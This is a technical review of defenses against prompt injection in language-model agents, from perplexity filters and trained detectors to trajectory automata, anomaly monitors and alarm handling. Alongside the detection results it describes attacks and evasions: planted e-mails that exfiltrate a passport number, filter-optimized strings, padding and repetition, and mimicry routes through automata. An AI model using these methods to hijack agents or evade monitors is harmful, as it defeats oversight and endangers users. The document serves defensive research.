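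Liu tested fifteen trained detectors, none based on perplexity, on benign tool outputs from AgentDojo and τ-bench. One, ProtectAI v2, flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of business e-mails, but 30.1% of the AgentDojo outputs and 66.9% of those from τ-bench. Another classified a message confirming a password change as an attack with complete confidence. Perplexity filters may fail on different outputs, but the results show that a detector's false positive rate on ordinary prose is a poor guide to its rate on tool outputs.

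False alarms also add up over a task, because an agent usually calls several tools. A detector that flagged 3.5% of AgentDojo outputs would have interrupted 12.4% of the tasks, and ProtectAI v2 would have interrupted 69.1%.

Setting a separate threshold for each tool should help, and is harder to exploit than setting one for each kind of prompt. The software picks the threshold based on which tool returned the text, so an attacker can't get a more lenient one by making an e-mail look like code. The attacker can still plant the text where a lenient threshold applies.

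### Google DeepMind's tests on Gemini

In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Google DeepMind tested a perplexity filter on early, now obsolete versions of Gemini 1.5. In the test scenario, a user asks for help with e-mail, and one of the retrieved messages contains instructions meant to make Gemini send the user's passport number to an attacker. The filter scored only the retrieved message, either as a whole or in windows.

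Three automated attacks generated the planted instructions. Beam Search produces strings of unreadable tokens, while Actor Critic and TAP produce natural language. No attack was optimized against the filter. The table shows the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro, in percent, and includes two defenses based on the text's meaning. In self-reflection, the model checks whether the text contains an injection, while the classifier defense uses a separate language model for the same check.

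| Defense | Actor Critic detected | TAP detected | Beam Search detected | Harmless e-mails flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 0 | 0 | 68.75 | 1 |
| Self-reflection | 100 | 98.7 | 100 | 2 |
| Classifier | 97.6 | 96.4 | 95.7 | 31.1 |

On the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash, the perplexity filter caught 75% of the Beam Search attacks and again none from Actor Critic. With no defense on Pro, the best Actor Critic text, which was readable, succeeded 98.2% of the time, nearly as often as the best Beam Search text, which was unreadable and succeeded 99.4% of the time.

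The detection rates are probably based on few examples, since they count distinct attack texts and 68.75% is exactly 11 out of 16. The harmless e-mails were all spam, which may explain the classifier's many false alarms, because its developers had trained it to recognize objectionable content. Testing only on spam also means that the perplexity filter's 1% false-alarm rate might not hold for invoices and personal letters.

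Google DeepMind concluded that there may be no single threshold or window length that suits all topics, because text on some topics, such as code, naturally has high perplexity. Its best window length was 20 tokens, the worst of the five lengths that Alshaalan and Rodrigues tried on jailbreak suffixes. The results may differ because Beam Search's strings were longer than those suffixes.

### Attackers who know about the filter

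In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested a perplexity filter on tool responses against attackers who knew about the filter. They used 100 cases in which a planted instruction is meant to make an agent take a harmful action or steal data. They intended the filter to catch only optimized strings, so they set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any response with a readable injection, which let all of those responses through.

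The perplexity filter caught 1% of the strings optimized to pass it. Those attacks succeeded more than half the time on both agents tested, including one based on Llama 3 8B that had followed only 9% of the original injections. Zhan and colleagues did not measure false alarms, so a stricter threshold might have caught more attacks without flagging too much harmless text. But the trained detector in the same study also did poorly against adapted injections, catching only 1% to 10% of them compared with 61% of the originals.

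Attackers can also use a cruder method to evade perplexity filters, which is to repeat the planted text. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* reports that planted documents had an average GPT-2 perplexity of 154.1, compared with 46.6 for clean ones, and that repetition erased this gap. Windowed perplexity should resist repetition better, because the first copy has no earlier copy to make it predictable.

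Windowed perplexity doesn't help much if the planted text reads naturally throughout. An agent with many tools picks one by reading short descriptions, and an attacker can plant a description that steers the choice. In a test with two collections of tools, each with seven planted descriptions per attack, whole-text perplexity caught at most one of the seven and windowed perplexity at most three. On the larger collection, the windowed filter caught no more than two of seven while flagging 2.99% of 9,650 harmless descriptions, or nearly 290. The researchers had chosen the threshold using 100 clean descriptions, too few to set a low false positive rate reliably.

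### Injections found on the public web

All of these attacks came from researchers. To study injections planted by other people, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl, along with two smaller sources, and confirmed 15,387 injections.

Most of the injections were simple and repetitive. 54 templates accounted for 95% of them, and 99% were explicit instructions to the model to abandon its task and do something else. The most common template was a demand for a quantity of random numbers. About 8,900 injections were meant to disrupt or degrade an AI system's output, 4,100 to stop it from reusing personal or copyrighted material, and 3,100 to reveal whether a visitor was a bot. About 1,500 were meant to promote a product, page or person, and only 13 to extract secrets. Some injections had more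 than one purpose.

About 87% of the injections would be invisible to human readers. Many were in page headers, comments or metadata, and others used tiny or low-contrast text. Khodayari and colleagues gave 100 of them to 13 models that were supposed to summarize the page. The models followed the injected instructions 3.9% of the time when they received plain text and 1.1% when they received HTML, where the markup can reveal that the text is hidden. Part of that difference arose because some HTML pages were too long for the models to process.

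Google reported similar results in April 2026 from its own scan of archived web pages. The injections it found were mostly pranks, attempts to influence search results and attempts to keep AI agents away, and they showed little sophistication. However, malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

A perplexity filter would probably miss most of these injections because they are short commands in plain English. However, neither survey measured their perplexity, and neither can show how common unreadable strings are, because both began by searching for familiar phrases. That search would have missed any injection made only of optimized tokens and most injections in other languages, which is why Khodayari and colleagues describe their count as a lower bound.

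They considered full-text perplexity but judged that it would take too much computation for more than 1.2 billion pages. A rough estimate supports that judgment. Their data came to about 200 tebibytes, which is some 45,000 tokens per page at four bytes per token. At the speed NVIDIA reports for GPT-2 Large, 115 milliseconds for a prompt of up to 2,048 tokens, a page would take about 2.5 seconds and the whole collection nearly a century on one GPU. They searched instead for 3,963 known phrases, using an algorithm that checks for all of them in a single pass. An agent that reads a few pages per task doesn't have this problem, especially if it extracts the text first.

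False alarms would have been as serious an obstacle as computing time. The survey found injections on 9,676 pages of the main crawl, or about one page in 124,000. A filter that caught all of them with a false positive rate of 0.1% would also have flagged 1.2 million harmless pages, giving it a precision of 0.8%. Searching for phrases was far more precise, although 57% of the matches in the main crawl were harmless. Google found that most such matches come from articles and teaching material about prompt injection.

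### Scoring a response against the conversation

Ordinary perplexity ignores the defender's main advantage, which is knowing what the agent asked for. Xu, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses*, make use of it by scoring each tool response twice. The first score uses only the tool's schema, a description of the tool and its data format. The second also uses the whole conversation so far, including the store's policy, the user's messages and earlier tool responses. For a response x of |x| tokens,

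$$S_0(x)=-\frac{1}{|x|}\ln p(x\mid\text{schema})$$

$$S_1(x)=-\frac{1}{|x|}\ln p(x\mid\text{schema, conversation})$$

$$G(x)=S_1(x)-S_0(x)$$

Both scores are average surprisals. S₀ is high if the response is unusual for that tool. G measures how much the conversation changes the model's predictions. It is normally negative, because the conversation makes a genuine response easier to predict. If the response contradicts something said earlier, G rises toward zero or above it. A long tracking number that appears nowhere else raises both scores, so it affects G less than it affects either score alone.

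Suppose an order record has 100 tokens, of which 8 are the identifier of the customer's payment method. Given only the schema, the identifier's tokens have a surprisal of 2.5 nats each and the others 1 nat each. S₀ is 1.12 whether the identifier is right or wrong, because the schema contains no information about which one belongs to this customer. If the correct identifier appeared earlier in the conversation, its tokens fall to 0.1 nats each, a wrong identifier's tokens rise to 6, and the other tokens in the record fall to 0.4.

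| Identifier in the record | S₀ | S₁ | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.12 | 0.38 | −0.74 |
| Wrong | 1.12 | 0.85 | −0.27 |

The wrong identifier raises G by 0.47. An ordinary perplexity check would not detect the error, because S₁ with the wrong identifier is still only 0.85, which corresponds to a perplexity of 2.3.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on simulated customer service for a shop, with Qwen3-8B as the scoring model. In 53 tasks where the agent looks up an order, they altered the response in one of three ways when the task allowed it, then compared the altered version's scores with those of the true response.

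| Change to the response | S₀ rose | G rose |
|---|---|---|
| Error message instead of the record | 53 of 53 | 45 of 53 |
| Wrong payment identifier | 18 of 37 | 30 of 37 |
| Wrong order status | 25 of 46 | 26 of 46 |

The schema alone was enough to detect the error messages, but it was almost no help in detecting the other two changes. G detected a wrong payment identifier in 30 of the 31 cases where the correct one had already appeared in the conversation, and in none of the six where the agent had not yet looked up the customer's details. G did little better than chance at detecting a wrong order status. In those cases, the user had usually described the order in their own words, or the contradiction followed only from the shop's policy, so the model had no earlier text to match.

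The study tested faults generated from templates, not ones written by attackers. It also compared each altered response with the true one, which a working filter wouldn't have. A filter would need a fixed threshold on G, and Xu and colleagues don't report the false positive rate this would produce. They expect irrelevant content, which would include many injections, to raise G, but they did not test this. They also expect a plausible false statement that contradicts nothing, such as an invented note about returns, to produce no signal.

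The method probably suits structured records better than e-mails and web pages, where attackers can most easily plant text. People read e-mail to learn things they don't already know, so the conversation may not make a genuine message much easier to predict. A short injection in a long document would also barely change an average over all its tokens, though a filter could compute G over shorter windows.

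G has one advantage over ordinary perplexity against an informed attacker. Someone who plants text on a web page usually can't see the conversation in which an agent will read it, and so can't calculate S₁ exactly. This may offer little protection, because many requests are easy to guess. Google DeepMind faced the same uncertainty in its attacks and dealt with it by optimizing the attack text over many invented conversations.

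A false response that both scores miss can still change what the agent does. In Xu and colleagues' test, a wrong order status sometimes made the model more likely to change the order than to check it. A monitor of the agent's actions might detect this shift.

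## Scoring what an agent does

A planted instruction does most of its harm when an agent acts on it by calling tools. A monitor can therefore ignore the instruction's wording and examine the trajectory, which is the recorded sequence of the agent's actions, their arguments and the results returned. If an agent does much the same things every day, a hijacked run may stand out because it contains an action the agent rarely takes.

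### Extra bits, given a record of normal runs

The novelty score of a trajectory x is the number of bits it costs to describe, given a record B of normal trajectories. With a file compressor, this is the same subtraction that removes overhead when scoring prompts, divided by the number of symbols in x:

$$\text{novelty}(x)=\frac{C(Bx)-C(B)}{|x|}$$

*Anomaly Sequences Detection from Logs Based on Compression* (2011) uses gzip in this way and explains the idea with short strings. If 1234, 1235, 1234 and 1235 are known to be normal, another 1235 takes only a few words to describe ("the second kind again"). Describing 1237 takes a few more, because it is a known pattern with its last character changed. Describing 32145 requires listing its characters one by one. gzip turns the four normal strings, 16 characters in all, into a 30-byte file, most of which is overhead.

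Wehner built compression checks into two plugins for Snort, a program that looks for intrusions in network traffic. But nobody appears to have published a test of gzip or NCD on the trajectories of language-model agents. The evidence for novelty scores on agents comes from related methods that use transition tables or neural networks instead of a file compressor.

### What goes into the record

Each step of a trajectory has a tool name, arguments and a result, and an operator must choose which to encode. Tool names alone give the shortest record. Replacing each name with a one-byte symbol makes the compressor measure the order of the calls rather than their spelling. But because this encoding omits the arguments, a payment to a regular supplier and a payment to a thief are encoded identically.

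Including the arguments fixes that but also adds dates, order numbers and random identifiers, which take many bits to encode even in harmless runs because they never repeat. A program can replace these values with their type, such as "date", and leave recipients, file paths and web domains unchanged.

Tool results are the least suitable part of an agent's activity to include in the score. Ten one-byte symbols for tool calls have almost no effect on a score that also covers tens of kilobytes of e-mails and web pages. The attacker also writes some of that text, and could lower the score per symbol by planting a long, ordinary passage. Scoring results separately, for example by their surprisal given the conversation, is probably better.

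The encoding also determines how much of the record gzip can use, since gzip can match new data only against the previous 32 kilobytes. If a run takes 4 kilobytes with arguments and results, a record of 500 runs takes about 2 megabytes, and gzip compares a new run with only the last eight. The score then depends on which runs happen to come last. With one byte per call and ten calls per run, the same record takes 5 kilobytes, so gzip can use all of it.

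But gzip is too coarse when each call is one byte, because it rounds its output to whole bytes, which can hide a difference of a few bits between two runs. A table of how often each action follows another avoids this by giving the code length directly, as −log₂ p bits for a step with probability p.

### An unusual payment

The table below uses the example of an office assistant that normally lists new e-mails, opens one, writes a reply and stops. In the attack, a planted instruction makes it send a payment instead of replying. The last row is a harmless request that no user has made before.

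| Run | Step probabilities | Total bits | Bits per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal: list, open, reply, stop | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.95 | 1.1 | 0.27 |
| Hijacked: list, open, pay, stop | 0.9, 0.8, 0.01, 0.9 | 7.3 | 1.8 |
| Hijacked, where payments are routine | 0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0.9 | 2.4 | 0.59 |
| New task: list, open, export calendar, stop | 0.9, 0.8, 0.001, 0.067 | 14.3 | 3.6 |

The probabilities come from counts with 1 added to each, as in the bigram filter for prompts. Suppose the assistant has 15 possible actions and has opened 985 e-mails, and that a payment came next 9 times. The estimated probability of a payment after opening an e-mail is (9 + 1)/(985 + 15), or 0.01. The assistant has never exported the calendar, so the estimate for an export after opening an e-mail is 1/1,000. There are also no counts for what follows an export, so each action gets a probability of 1/15 there.

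The unusual payment accounts for 6.6 of the hijacked run's 7.3 bits. In an office that pays invoices all day, the same payment adds 1.7 bits, and the run differs from others that include a payment only in the recipient. If the record includes account numbers, a supplier who receives one payment in 50 adds 5.6 bits, while an unknown eight-digit number adds about 26.6, even if it belongs to a genuine new supplier.

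The new task scores about twice as high as the hijacking, so any threshold low enough to flag the attack also flags the task. The score measures how unfamiliar a run is, and users often ask for unfamiliar things.

Dividing a run's total bits by its number of steps dilutes the signal, as it does in prompts. If the hijacked assistant also takes 36 ordinary steps at 0.27 bits each, its average falls to 0.42 bits per step, below that of a harmless four-step run with a routine payment. Without the division, a long normal run would score higher than a short hijacked one, since 40 ordinary steps total 10.6 bits. Scoring a run by its highest-scoring step or short stretch of steps avoids both problems, as windowed perplexity does for prompts.

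### Automata built from agent traces

The closest published work to this example is that of Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*. They turn a collection of trajectories into an automaton, a map of states connected by permitted steps, in three stages:

1. They put all the action sequences into a tree, in which runs that begin the same way share a branch.
2. They merge all points of the tree that follow the same action. For example, a coding agent that searches, edits and searches again goes back to the same "search" state, so the automaton contains a loop.
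3. They drop any step that occurs only once in the whole collection, unless it is the only way out of its state.

The result has one state per action plus a starting state. On twelve public datasets, this came to between 7 and 43 states, and construction took less than a second on one processor core. Cho and colleagues then score a run of n actions by its cross-entropy:

$$\text{cross-entropy}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2\frac{1}{p(a_i\mid q_i)}$$

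Here aᵢ is the action at step i and qᵢ is the state before it. This is the bits-per-step column of the table above.

The method works only if agents are fairly predictable, and the agents tested were. Knowing the previous action reduced the entropy of the next one by 51% to 68%. When the researchers shuffled the steps of real runs, the automaton rejected at least 99.9% of them on the datasets where they checked. On τ²-bench, a set of customer service tasks, a single automaton perfectly fitted the runs of four language models. The tools and instructions seem to shape an agent's routine more than the model does, so an operator might be able to keep the same automaton after replacing the model.

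Cho and colleagues also prove how many runs are enough to observe every normal step. For r possible steps, each with a chance of at least p of appearing in a run, the probability of missing any is at most δ after

$$N\ge\frac{1}{p}\ln\frac{r}{\delta}$$

independent runs. With 51 steps, p = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is 693 runs. If the rarest legitimate step appears in only one run in 1,000, it takes about 6,930. Until then, some harmless runs will contain steps that the record lacks.

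Features computed from the automaton predicted task failure with an AUROC of up to 0.94, meaning that a randomly chosen failed run scored above a randomly chosen successful one up to 94% of the time. On SWE-agent, which repairs software, a monitor could also rank failing runs above successful ones before they finished. But most of the labels record whether the agent completed its task, not whether someone hijacked it. An agent that gets stuck and repeats itself may be much easier to detect than one that efficiently does the wrong thing. One labeled dataset, ATBench, concerns safety, and its action names were only weakly related to the outcome.

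Harmless runs can also differ in order. In an example from *TraceAegis* (2025), a medical assistant whose patient has ankle pain and psychological discomfort may contact orthopedics and psychiatry in either order. TraceAegis therefore looks for small groups of calls whose internal order is stable and models how those groups fit together. *ProbGuard* (2025) uses transition probabilities to calculate the chance that an agent will reach an unsafe state, so it can flag a familiar step if that step often leads to one.

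### Learned trajectory detectors

Neural networks can learn what normal runs look like without a table of counts. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) trains a small network to condense each run into 128 numbers and reconstruct it from them. The network reconstructs a run poorly when it is unlike the training data, much as unusual text compresses poorly. It also learns which runs go with which tasks, so in principle it can accept a rare action that the user asked for, which a novelty score can't do.

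Advani trained the detector on 5,752 normal runs. To make anomalies for the tests, Advani had GPT-5 insert one to three unsuitable steps into normal runs. On roughly balanced test sets, the detector had an F1 of 0.88 to 0.94. Simpler detectors that averaged over all the steps reached 0.69 at best, because averaging diluted the bad steps. The full method still did worse on longer runs, with an F1 of 0.96 on runs of 2 to 5 steps and 0.87 on runs of 11 or more.

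Judging by its precision and recall, the detector flagged about 5% of normal runs. If 2% of runs were anomalous, only about one alarm in four would be real. Advani also tested it on two outside collections of failures and attacks, where it caught 86% and 92%. Those collections contain no normal runs, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

In *SKYNET*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) represent each run as a graph of which step led to which, which agent delegated to which, and where data went. They trained two networks on 4,494 benign runs, one for the content of the steps and one for the shape of the graph. The networks learned to separate each run from copies with small faults, such as too many retries or data taken from the wrong source. The system then groups the benign runs into 150 clusters and scores a new run by its distance from the nearest cluster. Using a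 single cluster cut recall from 95% to 66%, because there are many kinds of normal run.

SKYNET flagged 5 of 562 benign test runs (0.89%). It caught every anomaly in two collections and 83% of those in ATBench. Within ATBench, it caught 95% of direct prompt injections but only 74% of indirect ones. Zhang and colleagues describe runs with indirect injections as among the closest to benign behavior.

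Even the 74% may be too high. The benign runs all came from one collection, covering household tasks, science experiments and online shopping, while the anomalies came from three others. A detector could therefore score well by telling the collections apart. Zhang and colleagues removed clues such as the raw text and the size of the graph from the input of the graph-based detectors they compared with SKYNET, but they don't report doing so for SKYNET itself. The collections could also differ in their tools and kinds of task. The test had no benign runs from ATBench, so it can't show whether SKYNET was recognizing attacks or just runs from ATBench.

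### Rare attacks, new tools and a second benchmark

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations of trajectory detectors, including those of TraceAegis, Trajectory Guard and SKYNET. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples in test sets that also contained normal ones. No evaluation varied that share, six did not test on a second benchmark, and only one included adaptive attackers.

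To measure what such tests miss, Abbasi and colleagues ran their own detectors on AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 synthetic trajectories with 103 tools. They set each detector's threshold to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data. They also tested AlignmentCheck, a monitor from Meta that uses a language model to judge, from the user's request and the agent's actions, whether the latest action serves a goal the user didn't set. AlignmentCheck has its own decision rule. The last column of the table assumes that 2% of runs are attacks.

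| Detector | AUROC | Attacks caught | Harmless runs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior summary, such as run length and share of write actions | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 5.4% |
| Behavior summary and tool counts | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Behavior summary and tool sequence, read by a neural network | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% |

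At a 2% attack rate, the detector in the second row would raise 12 false alarms for each correct one, despite its AUROC of 0.879. If one run in 1,000 were an attack, its precision would be 0.4%. The detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless runs and 39% of harmless runs chosen to be hard to distinguish from attacks. At the 2% attack rate, its precision was therefore 11.7% when all the harmless runs were ordinary and 3.9% when all were hard.

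Unfamiliar tools reversed the ranking of the detectors. Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of a growing share of tools at test time. With every name hidden, the sequence detector fell from 0.936 to 0.674 and flagged 74% of harmless runs instead of 4.5%. The detector that combined the behavior summary with tool counts fell from 0.879 to 0.787, while the behavior summary alone stayed at 0.830. The ranking began to change when about half the tool calls used unfamiliar tools.

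The cause was an input missing from the network's training. The network used one symbol for all unknown tools, but every tool in the training data was known, so it never learned how to handle that symbol. Replacing a random 20% of the training symbols with "unknown" largely solved the problem. With all names hidden, the AUROC was then 0.794, and the false positive rate stayed between 5% and 7% throughout. A novelty score has a similar weakness, because it is designed to assign more bits to unfamiliar symbols. After an update that adds tools, harmless runs that use them would take extra bits to encode until the record included enough such runs.

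Abbasi and colleagues also found that their detectors relied heavily on the length of the tool results, which an attacker partly controls. Adding 1,200 characters to each injected result cut the share of attacks caught from 77% to 3% for the tool-count detector and from 68% to zero for the sequence detector. They did not check whether the longer injections would still have hijacked an agent.

Detectors trained on AgentDrift did no better than guessing on recorded runs from AgentDojo, with an AUROC of 0.47 to 0.52. The same methods reached 0.74 to 0.996 when trained on AgentDojo, so the task was learnable. The 0.996 came from a text classifier that had also scored 0.999 within AgentDrift, and it earned both scores mostly by learning how each benchmark was made. Five fixed attack phrases appear in 99.6% of AgentDojo's hijacked runs and in none of its benign ones. In AgentDrift, the text "2026"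 appears in 74% of the benign training runs and 5% of the attacked ones.

AlignmentCheck needed no training on either benchmark and reached 0.93 on AgentDojo, although Meta had tested its prompt on that benchmark. It checks whether an action fits the request, so it need not flag an unusual action that the user asked for. Its precision was still only 9.6% at a 2% attack rate. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 in place of Llama, precision rose to 32% on AgentDojo but fell to 5.4% on AgentDrift.

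Local data is of limited help in resetting a detector's threshold, because a new threshold changes the number of alarms but can't improve how the detector ranks runs. When an AgentDrift detector faced an unfamiliar kind of work, such as medical tasks, Abbasi and colleagues used 200 unlabeled runs from it to reset the threshold. This reduced the tool-count detector's false positives from between 50% and 72% to between 22% and 31%, but the sequence detector caught at most 27% of attacks after the reset.

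### A firewall tested against informed attackers

*Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (Dang, 2026) has the only audited evaluation with adaptive attackers. Dang's system, Praetor, builds an automaton from normal runs and blocks any tool call the automaton doesn't allow. Each state includes the current tool and the three before it. Praetor also checks arguments. Numbers must fall within a slightly widened normal range, categories must match a recorded value, and free text must be close in meaning to recorded text.

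The customer service agent in the test had 15 tools, but on average only 1.8 were allowed at any point. Across three kinds of structured work, Praetor cut the attack success rate from 79% to 2.2%. The rate was 8.6% for a travel planner and 12.6% for a research assistant, whose normal runs vary more. Praetor caused 2 of 100 harmless tasks to fail, so the true failure rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%.

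Part of this success came from an easy test. In the customer service scenario, 42% of the multi-step attempts to steal data failed because they ended with a tool that never appeared in the normal runs. The attacks and the normal runs also came from different benchmarks, as in the SKYNET test.

The automaton stopped more attacks when it remembered more of the earlier tools. Dang built attacks that take three normal steps before doing something harmful. All of them worked when the automaton remembered only one earlier tool, 45% worked when it remembered two, and none worked when it remembered three. But a longer memory divides the same record among more states, so some legitimate sequences become too rare to keep. With a memory of four tools, 3.2% of harmless tasks failed, and with five, 7.1% did. Cho and colleagues' automaton and the payment example look back only one step, so similar attacks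 could defeat them too.

Dang then gave attackers information about the defense in three ways:

- Attackers who had seen 90% of the normal runs succeeded 0.8% of the time.
- Attackers who could submit 100 calls and see whether Praetor allowed each one succeeded 1.2% of the time, although they discovered 88% of the permitted steps, including every step to a high-value tool.
- An attack that replaced words in the arguments with synonyms got past the text check in 18% of 500 attempts. Requiring exact matches for sensitive arguments, such as file paths, cut this to 0.4%, provided the operator had listed all of them.

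The order of the tools was therefore easy to discover, and the restrictions on arguments provided most of the protection. The 1.2% figure is encouraging but comes from one automated search limited to 100 attempts. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, people broke defenses that an automated search had failed to break.

The strictness becomes a problem when the agent changes. After Dang replaced a fifth of the tools, 24% of harmless tasks failed. Human reviewers had to approve 350 new sequences, an estimated 8.75 hours of work, to bring the failure rate down to 3.8%. Updating the record automatically would save that work but would let an attacker get a harmful sequence recorded as normal. An attacker could do the same while the operator is collecting the first record, so Dang recommends collecting it in a closed test environment.

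### Mimicry

Older intrusion detectors faced the same problem. They recorded the short sequences of system calls (requests to the operating system) that a program normally makes, and raised an alarm at unfamiliar ones. In 2002, David Wagner and Paolo Soto described mimicry attacks on these detectors, in which an intruder who knows the normal patterns inserts harmless calls between the ones the attack needs, so that every short sequence looks familiar.

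If an agent's transition table is known, finding the least surprising route to an attacker's goal is a shortest-path problem, with each step's surprisal in bits as its length. Suppose that in the office example the assistant looks up an invoice after 20% of the e-mails it opens, and makes a payment after 40% of those lookups. An injection that asks for the lookup first totals 4.3 bits over five steps, compared with 7.3 bits over four steps for the direct payment. A computer can quickly find the shortest route through an automaton with a few dozen states. The attacker still has to persuade the agent to follow that route, but an instruction that resembles the normal procedure may be more convincing.

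Some attacks use only permitted calls. In Dang's example, an agent reads one customer ticket after another, perhaps a hundred times. If each call is encoded as one byte, gzip can store the repeats as a single reference, so the novelty score per symbol is close to zero. To catch this, a defense must limit how often the agent can repeat a call or flag scores below a minimum.

Normal arguments are harder for an attacker to imitate than a normal order of calls, because the attacker's goal can require a specific argument. A thief has to name an account they control, and rewording can't change the account number. A list of approved recipients would block that payment even if every earlier step were normal, unless the thief is already an approved supplier. But many harmful actions don't require an unusual argument. A hijacked agent can cancel the order it was asked to check, or send a false answer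 to the customer who wrote in, using only tools, sequences and recipients that are already in the record.

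## Deciding what an alarm should do

When a prompt scores too high, the operator of a perplexity filter can block it, ask the user to rephrase it, paraphrase it automatically, send it to a slower but better check, or let it through and log it. Where attacks are rare, most alarms are false, so the choice should depend mainly on how each response affects harmless users.

### What a false alarm costs

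When an alarm blocks a harmless request, the user gets no answer. Blocking can also do damage that users don't see. *MemPoison* (2026) used GPT-2 to screen the notes an agent saves for later, discarding any with a perplexity above a threshold. Lowering the threshold from 200 to 75 cut the agent's accuracy from 0.86 to 0.71, because the filter also threw away useful notes.

Asking the user to rephrase adds one extra message if a typing error or an odd phrase caused the alarm. It doesn't help someone who has pasted an error log or writes in a language the scoring model was barely trained on, since they have nothing to reword. It also gives an attacker another try, and it can't work on web pages or tool outputs.

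Logging an alarm doesn't affect the user at first, but false alarms accumulate. At a false positive rate of 6.29%, someone who sends 20 harmless prompts a day averages about 25 alarms in 20 working days, and a programmer who pastes code may have several times that. An operator who suspends accounts after a fixed number of alarms would therefore shut out some of the heaviest legitimate users. A burst of alarms within minutes is better evidence of abuse, because it can come from someone testing variants of an attack. But logging doesn't stop the attack, and an attacker who tests variants on their own computer may send the service only the finished prompt.

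Jain and colleagues concluded that the filter could be valuable if the operator applies other defenses to flagged prompts, or uses the alarms in a wider effort to find malicious users.

### Paraphrasing a flagged prompt

One of those other defenses is to have a language model reword the prompt before it reaches the protected model. A good paraphrase keeps the meaning of an ordinary request but doesn't reproduce an adversarial suffix exactly enough for it to work. Jain and colleagues tested this in 2023, using GPT-3.5 to paraphrase the prompts. The table shows attack success rates in percent.

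| Model | GCG suffix, no defense | GCG suffix, paraphrased | Plain request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79 | 5 | 5 |
| Guanaco-7B | 96 | 33 | 31 |
| Alpaca-7B | 96 | 88 | 95 |

On the first two models, paraphrasing removed nearly all the benefit of the suffix. Alpaca complied with almost every plain request, so removing the suffix made little difference. Its compliance rate after paraphrasing was slightly lower than on plain requests because GPT-3.5 sometimes refused to paraphrase a harmful prompt.

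Paraphrasing every prompt lowered the quality of answers to ordinary instructions by about 10% on Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% on Guanaco. Part of the loss may have come from the paraphraser, GPT-3.5, answering some instructions instead of rewording them. If the operator paraphrases only the 6.3% of harmless prompts that the filter flags, a 10% loss on each lowers average quality by about 0.6%. The real loss could be larger, since flagged prompts often contain code or data that a paraphrase can corrupt.

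The same researchers tried a milder change, splitting words into smaller tokens at random. It cut the success rate only to 52% on Vicuna and Guanaco and didn't reduce it at all on Falcon. It also raised Vicuna's compliance with plain harmful requests from 6% to 11%, so paraphrasing looks like the better choice.

An informed attacker can target the paraphraser too. Jain and colleagues optimized a string that made Llama 2 7B, used as the paraphraser, return ten tokens of an adversarial prompt exactly. They expected such an attack to be harder if the attacker didn't know which model did the paraphrasing.

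Paraphrasing is less suited to attacks in ordinary language. According to Pratap and colleagues, the adversarial content of a semantic jailbreak is the prompt's meaning, which a faithful paraphrase preserves. In *Harmful Prompt Laundering* (2025), paraphrasing cut the success rate of disguised requests from just over 70% to between 44% and 49% on two models. However, if a system paraphrases only the prompts that a perplexity filter flags, most fluent attacks would never be paraphrased, because they raise no alarm.

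### Sending flagged prompts to a second check

A second check can be a content classifier or a language model asked whether the prompt is an attack. If a harmless prompt passes this check, the user notices only a short delay.

In the earlier example of 100,000 prompts, the filter flags all 100 attacks and, at the average rate for the plain 2023 filter, 6,284 harmless prompts. If the second check then flags 90% of those attacks and 2% of those harmless prompts, 90 true alarms and about 126 false ones remain, and precision rises from 1.6% to 42%.

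These rates for the second check are illustrative. *Agentic Security* (2026), a study of automated penetration testing, gives the general formula. Each stage multiplies the odds that an input is an attack by its likelihood ratio Λ, which is its recall divided by its false positive rate:

$$\text{odds after}=\text{odds before}\times\Lambda_1\times\Lambda_2$$

Here the odds are 0.001 × 15.9 × 45, or 0.72, which gives the same 42% probability. The formula holds only if the two stages err independently. If the second stage always repeats the first's errors, Λ₂ falls to 1 and the second stage adds nothing. *Agentic Security* warns that two prompts to the same model can amount to "one detector with extra latency".

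A content classifier measures something different from perplexity, which makes shared errors less likely but doesn't rule them out. The 6,284 flagged prompts contain an unusual amount of code, misspelling and foreign text, and many classifiers also do worse on those. If the second check flags 10% of them instead of 2%, it leaves 628 false alarms and a precision of 12.5%. An operator therefore has to measure the second check's rates on prompts the filter has already flagged, because a false alarm rate measured on ordinary traffic may be far too low.

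The second stage can't catch an attack that the first one missed. If 50 of the 100 attacks are in plain English and pass the filter, the two stages together catch 45. The second stage alone, run on every prompt, would catch 90 but would also raise about 2,000 false alarms.

*Escalate or Close* (2026) measured this loss on web requests, using a language model called Jev as the second stage. The first stage forwarded the 20% of traffic it ranked most suspicious. Jev alone escalated 99% of attempts to read files outside a permitted folder, a kind of attack left out of the training data. Adding an n-gram model as the first stage cut this to 19%, while using rules that scored how anomalous each request was cut it only to 97%. But the rules and Jev together escalated only 29% of attempts to bypass a login, because the rules gave 80% of those requests a score of zero, as they did most harmless traffic.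 A perplexity filter has the same problem with fluent jailbreaks, whose scores resemble those of harmless prompts.

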